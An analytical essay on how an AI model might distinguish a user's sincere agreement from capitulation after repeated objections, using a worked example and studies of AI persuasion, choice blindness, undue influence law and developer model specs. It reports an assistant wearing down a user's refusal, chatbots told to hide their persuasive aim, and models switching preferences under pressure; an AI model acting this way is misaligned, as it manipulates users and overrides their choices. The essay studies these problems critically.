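Moore and colleagues used language models as stand-ins for human participants and tested a persuader that only repeated, each turn, that a claim was true or that it was false. Two of the stand-ins changed their positions more in response to this repetition than to GPT-5's arguments. In one case, agreement with government censorship of the internet stayed at about 3% after GPT-5's arguments but reached 92%, or the equivalent on the opposing side, after bare assertion. It would be rash to assume that people behave like this.

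The direction of the change hardly matters here, because the persuader gave no reason for any change. Moore and colleagues treat the change as a defect in the stand-ins because "simply restating the proposition is not persuasion". They are probably right that repetition alone wouldn't persuade most people, but they didn't test this on human participants.

### When a further challenge still tests something

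According to the argument for the challenge test, a counter-reason gives a person a chance to show that she can respond to reasons. Mere repetition doesn't, so a yes to a repeated challenge doesn't mean the same thing as a yes to a new reason.

Suppose a new reason would convince 40% of the reasons-responsive users in the model, and 8% of those it doesn't convince give in to the pressure of another message. About 45% of the reasons-responsive users then say yes. The other users don't weigh the reason, and 20% of them give in as before. A yes is now more than twice as common among the reasons-responsive users, whereas after a bare repetition it was 2.5 times as common among the other users.

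A new reason doesn't remove the pressure, because the user still has to read and answer another message. Suppose the reason alone would persuade 40% of reasons-responsive users and none of the others, and that pressure independently makes half of each group give in. Then 70% of the first group and 50% of the second would say yes, so a yes would be only 1.4 times as common in the first group. If pressure alone would move 80%, the figures would be 88% and 80%. A good argument that would have been a fair test early in the conversation may therefore test very little after an hour of objections.

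Some evidence suggests that people's replies to new reasons reflect how they think. In earlier data that Costello and colleagues re-examined, the AI's evidence lowered conspiracy belief by nearly 20 points among people who scored fairly high on self-reported willingness to revise their beliefs, and by about 12 points among those who scored fairly low. But people reported this willingness about 12 days after the conversation, so changing their minds may have affected their answers. In one of the two statistical analyses, the evidence for and against a link was also about evenly balanced. Even if the link is real, the difference is too small to judge any one person by.

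The reason has to be new to the user, not just to the conversation. Ruth may have thought about the rota for weeks before she opened the laptop, and if so, she learned nothing from the assistant's second objection. The reason also has to matter. An assistant can always find another consideration, such as a better parking space, but a sensible person and an inattentive one would both ignore something so minor, so their refusals would look the same.

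Repeating a point can be fair when the user seems to have missed it. When the assistant raised the objection about the rota, Ruth replied that she still didn't want the job, which doesn't show whether she had understood the objection. The assistant could reasonably have asked whether she knew that the head of department draws up the rota. After she answered, asking again would have shown only how much repetition she would tolerate.

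The assistant went back to the money instead, so we can't tell from her "OK, you're right" whether the point about the rota had persuaded her.

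## How an assistant could tell agreement from capitulation

An assistant that can't tell what Ruth meant by "OK, you're right" could look for other signs that the point about the rota persuaded her. For example, it could ask her to put the point in her own words, or ask about the job again next week. These signs aren't conclusive, because people who have only given in sometimes show them and people who sincerely agree sometimes don't. The table gives a rough idea of how each of the four Ruths would respond.

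| Sign | Convinced by the rota | Defers to the assistant | Felt awkward | Wanted to go to bed |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Restates the reason in her own words | Yes | If she took it in | If she took it in | If that ends the conversation |
| Names what changed her mind | The rota | The assistant's knowledge | Borrows a reason | Borrows a reason |
| Applies the reason to a new case | Yes | Asks the assistant | If she understood it | Probably won't bother |
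| Keeps the view later and in private | Yes, if she remembers why | While she trusts the assistant | No | No |
| Resists a deliberately weak argument | Usually | Probably not | Not openly | Not if resisting takes effort |
| Still agrees when she is free to leave | Yes | Yes | Perhaps, to be polite | She leaves |

If Ruth agrees out of deference, she would probably still agree in private and when she was free to leave, because she means what she says. Those two signs can help identify sincere agreement, but they can't show whether she has reasons of her own.

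### What a single reply is worth

Suppose 100 users have just stopped objecting, and 60 of them genuinely agree while 40 have capitulated. These numbers are invented and leave out deference for simplicity. Before reading a reply from one of these users, the assistant should put the chance that she genuinely agrees at 60%.

Now suppose that 70% of the users who agree restate the reason, as do 30% of those who have capitulated. That is 42 users from the first group and 12 from the second. By Bayes' rule, the chance that a user who restates the reason agrees is

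(0.6 × 0.7) / (0.6 × 0.7 + 0.4 × 0.3) = 0.42 / 0.54, or about 78%.

In a hypothetical group of 100 users, 60 agree and 40 have capitulated. If 30% of those who agree and 60% of those who have capitulated type only "you're right", that reply comes from 18 users in the first group and 24 in the second. The chance that a user who sends it agrees is then 18 in 42, or 43%, down from 60% for the whole group. Four other users, all of whom have capitulated, change the subject.

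Each reply moves the estimate of whether the user agrees by a moderate amount. More than a fifth of users who restate the reason don't believe it, and over two fifths of those who type only "you're right" mean it.

### Explaining a change of mind

If Ruth can restate the point about the rota, she has at least read and understood it. But the assistant's version is still on the screen, and a tired person can reword a sentence without believing it. A reply that adds something the assistant didn't know is better evidence, though not proof, because it takes more work to fake. For example, she might write, "If I'm doing the rota, I can keep Thursdays free for choir."

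Asking her what changed her mind could reveal deference, since she might say that the assistant knows far more about careers than she does. But people often don't know what changed their minds. *Aligning to Illusions* (Wu, 2026) describes an experiment by Nisbett and Wilson in which people compared four identical pairs of stockings. They chose the far-right pair almost four times as often as the far-left pair. Nobody mentioned position as a reason, and they cited supposed differences between the stockings instead.

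The psychologists Petter Johansson and Lars Hall found that people will even explain choices they didn't make. *Manipulation Detection and Preference Alterations in a Choice Blindness Paradigm* describes their 2005 experiment, in which participants looked at pairs of photographs of women's faces and chose the more attractive one. The experimenter then showed them the photograph they had chosen and asked for their reasons, but on some trials secretly replaced it with the one they had rejected.

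When participants were shown a face they hadn't chosen as if it were their choice, they noticed only 13% of the swaps at the time. For the rest, they usually explained why they preferred the face they hadn't chosen. Johansson and Hall call this choice blindness. *Sad Facial Expressions Increase Choice Blindness* reports no significant difference between explanations of real and swapped choices in how certain, specific, emotional or complex they were.

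Wu repeated the experiment with text. Fifty people read pairs of answers from an AI system and picked the better one in each pair. On four trials per person, the next page showed the answer they had rejected, under a heading that said they had selected it. They noticed 9% of these swaps. One participant had chosen an explanation of why Lucifer is called the morning star, and then praised the swapped-in answer as "specific and accurate", although it wrongly called Lucifer a planet. When people missed a swap, their explanations for the choice were about as long as those for their real choices and took about as much time to write.

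Some participants may have noticed more than they reported. A few of the explanations in Wu's study fitted the original choice better than the swapped one, and *Restoring sight in choice blindness* uses pupil measurements as evidence that some people detect a swap without mentioning it. People also notice more when they care about the subject. Wu cites work on moral attitudes in which participants caught between a third and a half of the changes.

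Choice blindness shows that people can produce a convincing explanation with little effort, even when the reason they give can't have produced their choice. It isn't a model of capitulation, because a user who capitulates usually knows what she thinks. Ruth would certainly notice if the assistant claimed that she had wanted the promotion all along. But if people can give such explanations by mistake, someone who wants to get to bed can give one on purpose, so an assistant shouldn't be reassured by a fluent or detailed explanation.

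Wu asked 15 language models to choose between two answers, then calmly told each that it had chosen the one it rejected. Nine almost always objected, while the other six accepted the false claim between 4% and 33% of the time. Under explicit pressure to change their preference, most models did so, at a median rate of 91% across the 13 models that Wu could compare fairly. DeepSeek-V3 had called an answer unhelpful and repetitive, but praised it as focused and clear after being told it had preferred that answer.

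### New cases and weak arguments

The assistant could ask Ruth about a job she hasn't considered, as head of department at another hospital where the salary is the same but a central office draws up the rota. If control over her evenings persuaded her, this job should appeal to her much less. If she says she would accept it just as readily, the rota probably wasn't her reason.

Someone can apply an argument correctly without accepting it, as debaters do when they defend an assigned position. The awkward Ruth could work out that the second job lacks the advantage the assistant described. Her answer would show that she understood the argument, but she might still prefer her present work to either job.

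People who are sincerely persuaded may also fail this check. *Dialogues with AI Reduce Beliefs in Misinformation* found that conversations with an AI made people less likely to believe false claims but didn't give them a lasting ability to judge claims for themselves. They may have had good reasons to reject the claims they discussed but been unable to apply those reasons to new ones.

The assistant can also test agreement by following a good argument with a bad one. After Ruth says yes, it might add that the head of department's office has a better view. If she replies "good point" to that as well, her earlier yes looks less like a response to the argument about the rota.

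However, a person may sincerely accept a weak argument. *Arguments that Alter Minds* (2025) found that GPT-4o's arguments for and against an answer both swayed people's ratings of how plausible the answer was. In the experiments by Jones and colleagues, a chatbot persuaded about half of the people who disagreed with it to accept a wrong answer, and they seem to have believed that answer. So Ruth may fail the test because she is too tired to judge arguments well, or isn't good at judging them in general, rather than because she is capitulating.

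Passing the test doesn't prove much either, since it takes little thought to see that a nice view is a poor reason to take a job. A more plausible bad argument would test her better but would be more likely to mislead her.

### Asking again a week later

If Ruth agreed only to end the conversation, she has no reason to agree again once it is over. The assistant could ask her again the next week, preferably without restarting the argument. In Asch's line experiments, people yielded less often when they wrote their answers down, and a short form may similarly be easier to answer honestly than a chat message.

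Asking people to rate their agreement before and after a conversation can track changes in their views on personal decisions as well as on facts. Moore and colleagues had 106 participants choose a decision from their own lives, such as whether to leave a job for a less stressful one, and rate how far they agreed with it before and after talking with an AI. Their ratings changed significantly more than those of a control group who had unrelated chats.

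Suggestibility researchers have a way to measure what remains of a suggestion after a delay. In an extended version of the Gudjonsson test, participants come back a week after the interview and retell the story from memory. Researchers then measure "delayed suggestibility" by counting how many details from the misleading questions appear in the retelling.

In *The relationship of compliance with immediate and delayed suggestibility*, Gudjonsson, Giostra and colleagues (2024) used this method with 454 Italian children aged 10 to 15. In the interview, the children gave in to an average of 7.5 of the 15 misleading questions. A week later, their retellings included an average of only 0.7 misleading details.

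The children who changed the most answers after criticism did not include more false details in what they recalled a week later (correlation 0.05). Giving in to misleading questions before any criticism was weakly related to later recall (correlation 0.22). This suggests that answers people change under pressure are especially unlikely to become part of what they believe.

But the contrast between 7.5 and 0.7 exaggerates how much the children had only been going along. They had to volunteer the details, and by then they could recall only about 11 of the story's 40 correct ones. A child who still believed that the story included a dog might not have mentioned it. Recalling a story is also different from deciding whether to take a job.

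*How do omission and commission errors of trait memory distrust relate* (Gudjonsson, Giostra and Vagni, 2026), a later study of 229 adults, compared two kinds of vulnerability. One questionnaire measured compliance, or how far people go along with others to please them or avoid conflict. The other measured how much they distrusted their own memories.

| Questionnaire | Correlation with giving in after criticism | Correlation with false details a week later |
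|---|---|---|
| Compliance | 0.35 | −0.03 |
| Distrust of one's own memory | 0.30 | 0.33 |

Compliant people gave in more during the interview but were no more likely to include the false details later. People who distrusted their memories gave in more and were also more likely to include the false details later. This is roughly the difference between the Ruth who finds it awkward to say no again and the one who thinks the assistant must know better, so there is reason to expect that asking later would tell them apart. However, compliance did help to predict delayed suggestibility once the analysis accounted for other factors, and the two were weakly related in the study of children.

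### Why a view that lasts may still be badly founded

Views that people take from a chatbot can persist. In *Brief chatbot interactions produce lasting changes in human moral values*, Teng, Zhong and colleagues (2026) asked 53 people to rate how immoral various acts were, from 1 (not at all) to 9 (extremely). In one of these acts, a manager promotes a relative who performs poorly. After each rating, the participant talked with a chatbot for five minutes and then rated the same act again.

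The chatbot tried to change the participant's rating of four of the eight acts without saying so. It argued for leniency if the rating was above 5 and for a stricter view if it was below 5. For the other four acts, a chatbot discussed a neutral topic, such as whether the participant preferred cats or dogs. Participants rated all the acts again about two weeks later.

| What the chatbot did | Before | Just after | Two weeks later |
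|---|---|---|---|
| Argued for a stricter view (26 people) | 3.2 | 4.4 | 4.7 |
| Argued for leniency (47 people) | 7.5 | 7.0 | 6.8 |
| Talked about something neutral (47 people) | 5.6 | 5.5 | 5.4 |

The study is small, and its design makes the size of the effect uncertain. The chatbot always pushed towards the middle of the scale, and extreme ratings tend to drift that way when people answer a second time. The neutral conversations don't fully rule out drift as an explanation, because the ratings for those acts started near the middle. Teng and colleagues say additional analyses excluded it. Participants may also have remembered their earlier ratings and tried to be consistent.

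If the changes are real, participants probably accepted the new view rather than only complying outwardly. They gave the last ratings through an online link two weeks later, when they had no chatbot to please or conversation to end.

That doesn't mean they had good reasons for it. The chatbot chose its side based on the participant's first rating, not on the merits of the case. If someone who gave the manager a 7 had given a 3 instead, the chatbot would have argued the opposite, and she might have held the opposite view two weeks later. Some participants may have heard excellent arguments, but checking whose ratings lasted won't identify them. A mistaken belief can last for years if nothing corrects it, and a belief based on deference can last as long as the person trusts the source.

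Participants also rated the persuading chatbot as no more convincing than the one that talked about cats and dogs, which is another reason to doubt that people can say what changed their minds.

Other effects of talking with an AI disappear within weeks. In *Challenging Partisan Expectations Reduces Political Polarization* (Kim, Seckin and colleagues, 2026), 1,983 American adults talked with a chatbot that presented itself as a Democrat or a Republican. People whose chatbot was from the other party but shared their view on an issue felt warmer towards that party afterwards. At least four weeks later, nearly all the study's effects had gone, and people's own positions on the issues never measurably moved. The warmer feelings could still have been sincere while they lasted, so if Ruth later said no, that wouldn't prove she had capitulated.

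### Acting when nothing forces it

The assistant could also wait to see whether Ruth takes the job. That is a much bigger commitment than typing three words, and she is unlikely to make it just to get to bed. But people can act on an assistant's suggestion for reasons that have little to do with its argument.

In *Artificial intelligence can persuade people to take political actions*, Kobi Hackenburg and colleagues had AI models try to persuade 14,779 UK adults to sign real petitions on subjects such as protecting trees or changing the voting system. To sign, participants had to go to a separate website, enter their name and email address, and agree to receive updates from the organisation behind the petition. They could stop at any point, and the researchers counted only those who completed every step as having signed.

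The persuasive conversations raised signing by 12.8 percentage points in the first experiment and 19.7 points in the second, compared with a conversation on a neutral topic. But the effects on attitudes and on signing were not significantly correlated across versions of the conversation (the correlation was 0.05 for the 15 versions in the first experiment and 0.18 for the eight in the second).

These correlations compare versions of the conversation, not individual people, so a person's attitude could still affect whether she signs. Eight versions are also too few to rule out a fairly strong relationship, especially since all of them raised signing by similar amounts, from 16.2 to 23.7 points.

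People who signed without changing their attitudes had not necessarily capitulated. The effect on signing was concentrated among people who already supported the petition, and the effect on attitudes among those who didn't. The supporters may have needed only a prompt. Similarly, if Ruth had privately wanted the promotion but kept putting off the letter, she could accept the promotion after talking with the assistant without having learned anything from the rota.

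The people in these experiments were free to abandon the petition, so a signature is better evidence of agreement than a tick in a box they had to fill in to continue. An assistant could similarly tell Ruth that it has saved everything and that she can close the window without answering. If she still says she wants the job, she isn't saying so to end the conversation.

A user who says she agrees may only be trying to be polite. If she closes the window instead, the assistant learns very little, because someone who was convinced might also leave to go to bed. When users are free to leave, the answers of those who stay are more trustworthy, but the assistant gets fewer answers.

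### Short replies and "fine"

All these checks require the user to do more. An assistant could instead look for signs of reluctance in the messages it already has, such as a reply that is much shorter than usual.

An assistant can tell little from the length of a reply alone. *From Retrieval to Synthesis* (2026) sorted messages that people had sent to ChatGPT and found that short ones such as "ok thank you!" often came at the end of a successful exchange. "Fine" can mean that the user is happy with a suggestion or tired of hearing about it, and a typed message has no tone of voice to show which.

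A change from how the person usually writes may be more informative than a single message. *Beyond Fluent Responses* (Saito, Numaya and colleagues, 2026) studied 107 conversations in which users had marked the ChatGPT replies that dissatisfied them, and tested whether software could identify those replies from what the user wrote next. Given only the user's message, GPT-5.1 scored about 26%, where guessing would score about 18% and a perfect detector 100%.

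One method that looks for unusual messages improved from 20% to 33% when it could also use the user's previous message. The dissatisfied messages that benefited from this comparison averaged about 10 words, compared with 28 for those the software could detect more consistently. In one case, a user asked for a profile text for a shop that sells Apple Watches, then wrote only "SHORTER".

These results are modest, and dissatisfaction is different from capitulation. Someone can dislike an answer and say so, or be happy with an assistant while only pretending to agree with it.

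Ruth's earlier refusals might also be informative. In the Gudjonsson test, some people reject a misleading question with an explanation, such as that the story never mentioned it. Others just say no or that they don't know. The more often the children explained their refusals, the lower they tended to score on compliance (a correlation of −0.33). The link was weaker for a plain no (−0.22) and for "don't know" (−0.15). Ruth answered the first objection by saying that she had thought about the money and the second by repeating that she didn't want the job, and then she gave in. This could mean that she was running out of energy to argue, but that is only a guess, because Gudjonsson and colleagues compared different children and didn't follow how one person's refusals changed.

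The message just before Ruth's yes may be the most useful evidence in the transcript. A new argument may have persuaded her, but if she agrees after mere repetition, the assistant should start from a lower estimate that she really agrees. Suppose that only 30 of 100 users who say yes after mere repetition genuinely agree. With the same likelihoods as before, the chance of genuine agreement is then 50% if the user restates a reason and 18% if the user says only "you're right".

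### Whether a language model would notice

The closest research on whether language models can detect reluctant agreement concerns other gaps between what people write and what they think. For *ThoughtTrace* (Jin, Li and colleagues, 2026), 1,058 people talked with AI models about their own tasks and privately noted why they sent each message and what they thought of each reply. One user, preparing for a trip, thought the assistant's checklist was generic and didn't account for the conference she was travelling to. Her next message mentioned neither problem and only asked for a more structured breakdown.

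Jin and colleagues found that even leading models had difficulty inferring users' unstated thoughts from the conversation. Models that could read those thoughts predicted what users would do next about 42% better than they did without them. A conversation therefore leaves out a good deal that affects what the user does.

Liu, Luo and colleagues (2026), in *Illusion of Alignment*, looked for disagreements hidden behind apparent agreement. They had an AI write conversations between two colleagues who seemed to agree but differed on points neither raised. In one example, a manager tells an engineer to learn "Torch", meaning the old software, and the engineer agrees but studies its modern successor.

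The researchers tried three ways of finding these disagreements with GPT-5.4. First, they asked the model to list them. Second, they had it write multiple-choice questions, which simulated versions of the two colleagues answered separately, so that any difference in their answers would reveal a disagreement. Third, they gave the model the colleagues' private goals, assumptions and thoughts before it wrote the questions.

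| Method | Hidden disagreements found | Share of the model's attempts that were right |
|---|---|---|
| Listing them from the conversation | 36% | 30% |
| Questions answered separately | 58% | 45% |
| The same, with access to private thoughts | 84% | 85% |

A much smaller model with access to participants' private thoughts found 73% of the disagreements, more than GPT-5.4 found without them. So the main difficulty was missing information, which a more capable model can't necessarily make up for. But training did help a small model infer some of it. In 18 real meetings, its questions uncovered an average of 2.9 disagreements per meeting that the participants confirmed they hadn't voiced.

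This method might work less well on capitulation. The engineer answers honestly because he doesn't know that he disagrees with his manager. Ruth is tired and knows that she disagrees, so if she can see what a question is for, she can pick whichever option will end the conversation.

Ruth's case is easier in one respect, because she plainly refused twice before she agreed. An assistant only needs to notice that her last message conflicts with the earlier ones. But according to *Towards Proactive Detection of User-Side Implicit Conflicts in Human-LLM Dialogue* (2026), language models rarely point out such conflicts when they haven't been told to look for them. They tend to follow the latest message, so Ruth's assistant would probably just start writing the letter of acceptance.

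Models may also explain reluctance away. *When Clients Stop Following* (2026) compared counselling dialogues and found that GPT-5.4 tended to respond to a client's vagueness and hesitation by explaining them fluently and sympathetically. A system trained to work with resistance discussed it openly. An AI judge may prefer the smoother dialogue, according to the study. An AI rating Ruth's conversation might similarly score it highly because it ended in agreement.

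### What a check does to the person being checked

Each check also puts some pressure on the user. If the assistant asks Ruth to explain why she changed her mind, she has one more message to answer at eleven at night. If it accepts her explanation and stops, it has rewarded her for giving one, just as it rewarded her for saying yes. A new case gives her more to think about, and a weak argument is still another argument for taking the job. Even a question the following week reopens a subject she may have hoped was closed.

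A check can also help create the agreement it is supposed to detect. One strategy in Hackenburg and colleagues' petition experiments was to lead people through increasingly specific commitments, from values they shared to a stated intention and then a pledge. It raised signing by 20.6 points. An assistant that asked Ruth whether she saw the point about the rota, then whether it would give her more evenings, and then whether she would take the job would be doing much the same thing, even if it only meant to check. The other strategies worked about as well, so the commitments themselves may not be why people signed.

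Explaining a view can make a person more inclined to hold it. Wu cites studies of choice blindness in which researchers secretly swapped people's choices or reversed their answers to political questions. People who had defended a swapped choice carried it over into later choices, and the reversed political answers shifted how people intended to vote.

Repeating a check also makes its result less informative. In the invented example, 42 users typed only "you're right", and 18 of them meant it. Suppose the assistant asks all 42 for a reason, and 16 of the 18 who agree and 12 of the 24 who capitulated give one. A user who gives a reason then has a 16 in 28, or 57%, chance of agreeing, up from 43%. If the assistant keeps asking until all 42 have given a reason, the 24 who capitulated will have explained a view they don't hold, and the chance will be back at 43%.

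## What to do with an agreement that may be capitulation

Ruth has typed "OK, you're right", and the assistant can't tell whether she means it. No check can settle the question, but the assistant still has to do something next. If it sends the hospital an acceptance when she only wanted to go to bed, it overrides her choice. If it refuses to believe her when the point about the rota did persuade her, it treats her as someone who can't change her mind.

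### Four ways to respond

The simplest response is to take Ruth's yes at face value and draft the acceptance letter. Adults generally expect others to act on what they say, and Lee's view that denying someone's autonomy carries a heavy burden of proof also supports this response. It works well if Ruth followed the argument, and if she was deferring, it gives her what she asked for. But if she agreed out of awkwardness or fatigue, she gets a letter she doesn't want.

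The assistant could instead return to her earlier decision and draft the refusal. She had thought about the money before the assistant mentioned it, and the third objection gave her no new reason to change her mind. But drafting the refusal would contradict the last thing she said. It would also make the conversation pointless, since an assistant that won't accept agreement shouldn't argue. And her first decision may have been the worse one if she hadn't known who draws up the rota.

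A third possibility is to ask again in the morning, when saying no is much easier for her. Asking "Are you still happy to accept?" would treat the acceptance as settled. It would be fairer to remind her that she first wanted to turn the job down and later agreed to take it, and then ask which letter she wants. The assistant should ask once and treat either answer as final.

Finally, it could leave the matter open by telling her that nothing has gone to the hospital and that she can come back to it whenever she likes. It then doesn't have to judge whether she was sincere. But if the hospital wants a reply by nine, missing the deadline may amount to refusing.

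For Ruth, a mixture looks best. The assistant can draft both letters, send neither, and let her choose after she has slept.

### What a mistake would cost

How sure the assistant needs to be depends on what it is about to do. Suppose that sending an unwanted acceptance would cost Ruth five hours of apologies and phone calls, while waiting until morning would cost her five minutes if she meant her yes. If *q* is the chance that she meant it, sending the letter tonight is better only if

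5*q* > 300(1 − *q*), which means *q* must be above 98%.

Drafting the acceptance requires less certainty than sending it, because she can delete an unwanted draft in a minute. Drafting tonight is worthwhile whenever 5*q* is more than 1 − *q*, which means whenever *q*, the chance that her agreement is genuine, is above about 17%. In the invented examples used earlier, that chance was 78% for a user who restated the reason and 18% for one who typed only "you're right" after a bare repetition. On those figures, the assistant could reasonably draft the acceptance in both cases but shouldn't send it in either.

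Counting only minutes leaves out the insult of not being believed. If Ruth sincerely agreed, and being made to wait bothered her as much as losing an hour, the assistant would still need to be 83% sure before sending. The calculation changes far more if the offer expires at midnight, because she could then lose a job she wants by waiting. In that case the assistant should tell her that the letter can't be taken back and ask plainly whether to send it, without arguing the point again.

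The assistant also has more reason to check a yes that favours what it argued for. Ruth's "you're right" goes the way the assistant was pushing, so pressure is a possible explanation. If she had listened to three objections and still written "I'm turning it down", pressure from the assistant could not explain her answer.

The need is even greater when someone profits from the agreement. Suppose the assistant had been urging Ruth to buy a more expensive subscription. The company that runs the assistant would gain from treating her tired "fine" as sincere, so it would be a poor judge of whether she meant it. A fixed rule, such as never charging anyone until the next day, would be safer than relying on the assistant's reading of her mood.

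### A resignation after 40 hours without sleep

Courts have long had to decide what to do with agreements that may be capitulation. Justice Fleming's 1966 opinion for the California Court of Appeal in *Odorizzi v. Bloomfield School District* concerns the resignation of an exhausted schoolteacher, Donald Odorizzi. Police arrested him in June 1964 on charges of homosexual activity, then a crime in California, and he signed his resignation the next day. The charges were dropped a month later, but in September the school district refused to take him back.

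Odorizzi said that he had just been arrested, questioned and released on bail, and had gone 40 hours without sleep, when the superintendent and the principal came to his apartment. According to him, they said that they had his interests at heart and that there was no time to consult a lawyer. He said they also told him that they would dismiss him and publicise the arrest unless he resigned at once, in which case they would keep it quiet and he could find work elsewhere.

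The court rejected most of his claims but found that his account described undue influence, which Fleming defined as persuasion that "overcomes the will without convincing the judgment". It found no duress, because the district had a legal right and a duty to begin dismissal proceedings, and it held that he had not set out a case of fraud or mistake. Undue influence is close to what capitulation means here, and it requires neither a lie nor an unlawful threat.

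Undue influence requires a person who is unusually easy to pressure and someone who applies too much pressure, though more of either can make up for less of the other. The weakness can be temporary, and Fleming thought exhaustion and emotional turmoil might be enough. In an earlier case that the opinion cites, an agent spent two hours persuading a hospital patient in a cast to sign away her injury claim for a small sum. She signed to end the interview, and the court held that he had used undue influence.

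Fleming also listed seven signs of excessive pressure, several of which usually appear together. A chat could show all of them.

| Sign of overpersuasion | What it might look like in a chat | Ruth's conversation |
|---|---|---|
| An unusual or inappropriate time | The assistant brings up a big decision late at night | Past eleven, though she raised the subject |
| An unusual place | It asks for a binding yes in the middle of an unrelated task | No |
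| A demand to finish at once | It presses her to let it send the letter now | No |
| Extreme emphasis on the dangers of delay | It warns that the job will be gone by morning | No |
| Several persuaders against one person | It brings in other agents that recommend the job | No |
| No adviser on the person's side | She has nobody to consult during the conversation | Yes |
| Claims that there is no time for advice | It tells her not to wait for her sister's opinion | No |

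Ruth's case looks weak by this standard. Many people talk to assistants alone and late in the evening, so those two signs are weak evidence of pressure. Repetition, the main problem in her conversation, isn't among the seven, although Fleming cites cases of "constant importuning" and "persistent nagging" of elderly spouses.

The appeal court also warned against using undue influence to escape an ordinary bad bargain. A woman who buys a dress on impulse can't return it merely because the saleswoman used all her wiles. The court never decided whether Odorizzi's story was true, because the trial court had dismissed his complaint without hearing evidence. The appeal court held only that the facts he alleged, if proved, could justify undoing the resignation.

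An assistant should be more careful than this standard requires, because it can check with the person before anyone acts on the agreement. A court has good reason to hold people to their word, since others may already have relied on what it is being asked to undo.

### A night to think it over

Fleming described how the district could have avoided the dispute. The superintendent could have called Odorizzi into his office during working hours a day or two later, explained the options, told him he was free to consult a lawyer, and let him think about it overnight.

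Cooling-off periods routinely give buyers time to reconsider. EU consumer law generally lets people withdraw from an online or doorstep purchase within 14 days without giving a reason. In the United States, a federal rule gives buyers three business days to cancel many sales made in their homes. Buyers don't have to show that they were pressured, so nobody has to determine whether they really meant to agree.

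That is a large advantage for an assistant, which is bad at telling whether Ruth is convinced or tired. If it holds every important letter until the next morning, it treats her the same way in both cases and doesn't accuse her of insincerity. But it shouldn't copy the consumer rules exactly. A purchase usually stands unless the buyer cancels it, which suits returnable goods. A letter to an employer is harder to take back, so the assistant should send it only after Ruth confirms it.

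### Asking again for a choice already made

European law also addresses repeated requests. Article 25 of the Digital Services Act, which Prighter's *Online interface design and organisation* (2025) reproduces, prohibits providers of online platforms from designing or running their interfaces in ways that deceive or manipulate users or otherwise materially impair their ability to make free and informed decisions.

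The article lets the European Commission issue guidelines on particular practices, including asking people again for a choice they have already made, especially through pop-ups, but it doesn't ban such requests by name. *Recital 67*, part of the Act's explanatory introduction, includes them among the practices the ban should cover. DSA Observatory's *Investigation* also lists them as examples of prohibited design, and reports that platforms still manipulate users' choices.

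The rule probably doesn't apply to Ruth's conversation. The Act defines an online platform as a service that stores its users' information and spreads it to the public, as a social network or marketplace does, and a private chat doesn't do that. Article 25 also excludes practices that EU law on unfair commercial practices or data protection already covers. The Commission has consulted on a further law, the Digital Fairness Act. Osborne Clarke's *Digital Fairness Act Unpacked* includes "nagging" and "click fatigue" (making people click through too many steps to get the option they want) among the practices under review.

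Lawmakers are understandably worried about repeated requests, which can increase agreement without giving users a reason to agree or even tiring them. Suppose 100 undecided users are equally likely to say yes or no each time they are asked. After one request, about 50 have said yes. If the service accepts every yes but asks the others again, the total rises to about 75 after the second request and 88 after the third.

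An assistant that rechecked only the yeses would produce the opposite bias. About 25 of the 100 would say yes twice. For a decision like Ruth's, that bias is easier to defend, because it favours what she had chosen before the assistant started arguing. It would still be unfair for the assistant to keep asking someone who had changed her mind for good reasons until she changed it back.

A second objection is harder to judge when it gives a new reason. When the assistant raised the rota, it asked Ruth to reconsider a choice she had made, but it also told her something that might matter to her. Treating that like a pop-up would discourage assistants from mentioning facts users would want to know.

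### What developers tell their assistants

*Introducing the Model Spec*, which presented OpenAI's first public rules for its models in 2024, lists "Don't try to change anyone's mind" among their default behaviours. An assistant that followed this default strictly wouldn't have worn Ruth down, but it might not have told her about the rota either.

OpenAI's *Model Spec* (2025) aims to maximise users' autonomy as far as is safe and feasible. OpenAI's *Inside our approach to the Model Spec* (March 2026) explains the current rules, which include a commitment to optimise responses for the user's benefit and not for revenue. It also gives the example of a user who wants a business plan for a tobacco company. The model should help write the plan, and it breaks the rules if it insists that the user first justify the business ethically. By the same reasoning, Ruth shouldn't have to win an argument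 before the assistant will draft her letter.

Anthropic's rules for Claude, set out in *Claude's Constitution* (Askell, Carlsmith and colleagues, 2026), address disagreement more directly. If a user wants a bug fixed in a way Claude thinks is wrong, Claude can voice its concerns but should then try to fix it the user's way. If a user wants to pursue a risky personal venture, Claude may express concern but should respect that the decision is the user's. Claude should also volunteer information the user would want, be wary of promoting its own views, and never create false urgency. Askell and colleagues acknowledge that Claude's behaviour may not always match these intentions.

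Under these rules, the assistant could have mentioned the rota and then written the refusal. The rules are less helpful once Ruth has given in, because she has now made two decisions and "respect the user's decision" doesn't specify which one to respect.

Another suggestion in the constitution is more useful here. Because so many people send Claude similar messages, Askell and colleagues recommend imagining 1,000 users sending the same one and choosing the best reply to all of them. Suppose 1,000 users refuse twice, then type "you're right" after the assistant repeats itself without a new argument. If 18% mean it, acting on the agreement fails 820 people and ignoring it fails 180. Offering both letters without sending either briefly delays all of them.

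### Whether to announce an attempt to persuade

The assistant could also have told Ruth at the start that it would argue for the promotion. Askell and colleagues consider it a warning sign of manipulation if Claude tries to influence someone in a way it wouldn't be comfortable revealing. Telling Ruth would at least have let her decide whether she wanted to hear the argument.

Rauchfleisch and Jungherr (2026) tested the effects of such openness in *Toward Meaningful Transparency for AI Chatbots*. They had 1,500 UK adults talk with a chatbot that used facts and evidence to argue for one of 60 policies and was instructed to hide its aim. One group saw no notice. Another saw a prominent label identifying the chatbot as an AI, which resembles what the EU's AI Act has required of chatbot providers since August 2026. The third saw the label, the warning "This chatbot is instructed to change your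 opinion", and the chatbot's actual instructions, including the one to conceal its purpose.

| What participants saw | Average shift towards the chatbot's position, on a 100-point scale |
|---|---|
| No notice | 12.6 points |
| AI label | 13.1 points |
| AI label, persuasive aim and instructions | 6.3 points |

After statistical adjustment, revealing the chatbot's aim and instructions cut persuasion by 6.8 points compared with the label alone. Participants who saw this information also reported silently arguing against the chatbot more, by about half a point on a seven-point scale. They didn't get noticeably angrier, and they wrote slightly more messages than the group that saw no notice, so they weren't resisting by leaving early.

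The label probably failed because at least 98% of people realised they were talking with an AI even without it. This fits an earlier finding by Boissin and colleagues, reported by Rauchfleisch and Jungherr, that dialogue about conspiracy beliefs was about equally persuasive whether people thought they were talking with an AI or a person. That finding concerns who is speaking, so it doesn't conflict with an effect of revealing the speaker's aim.

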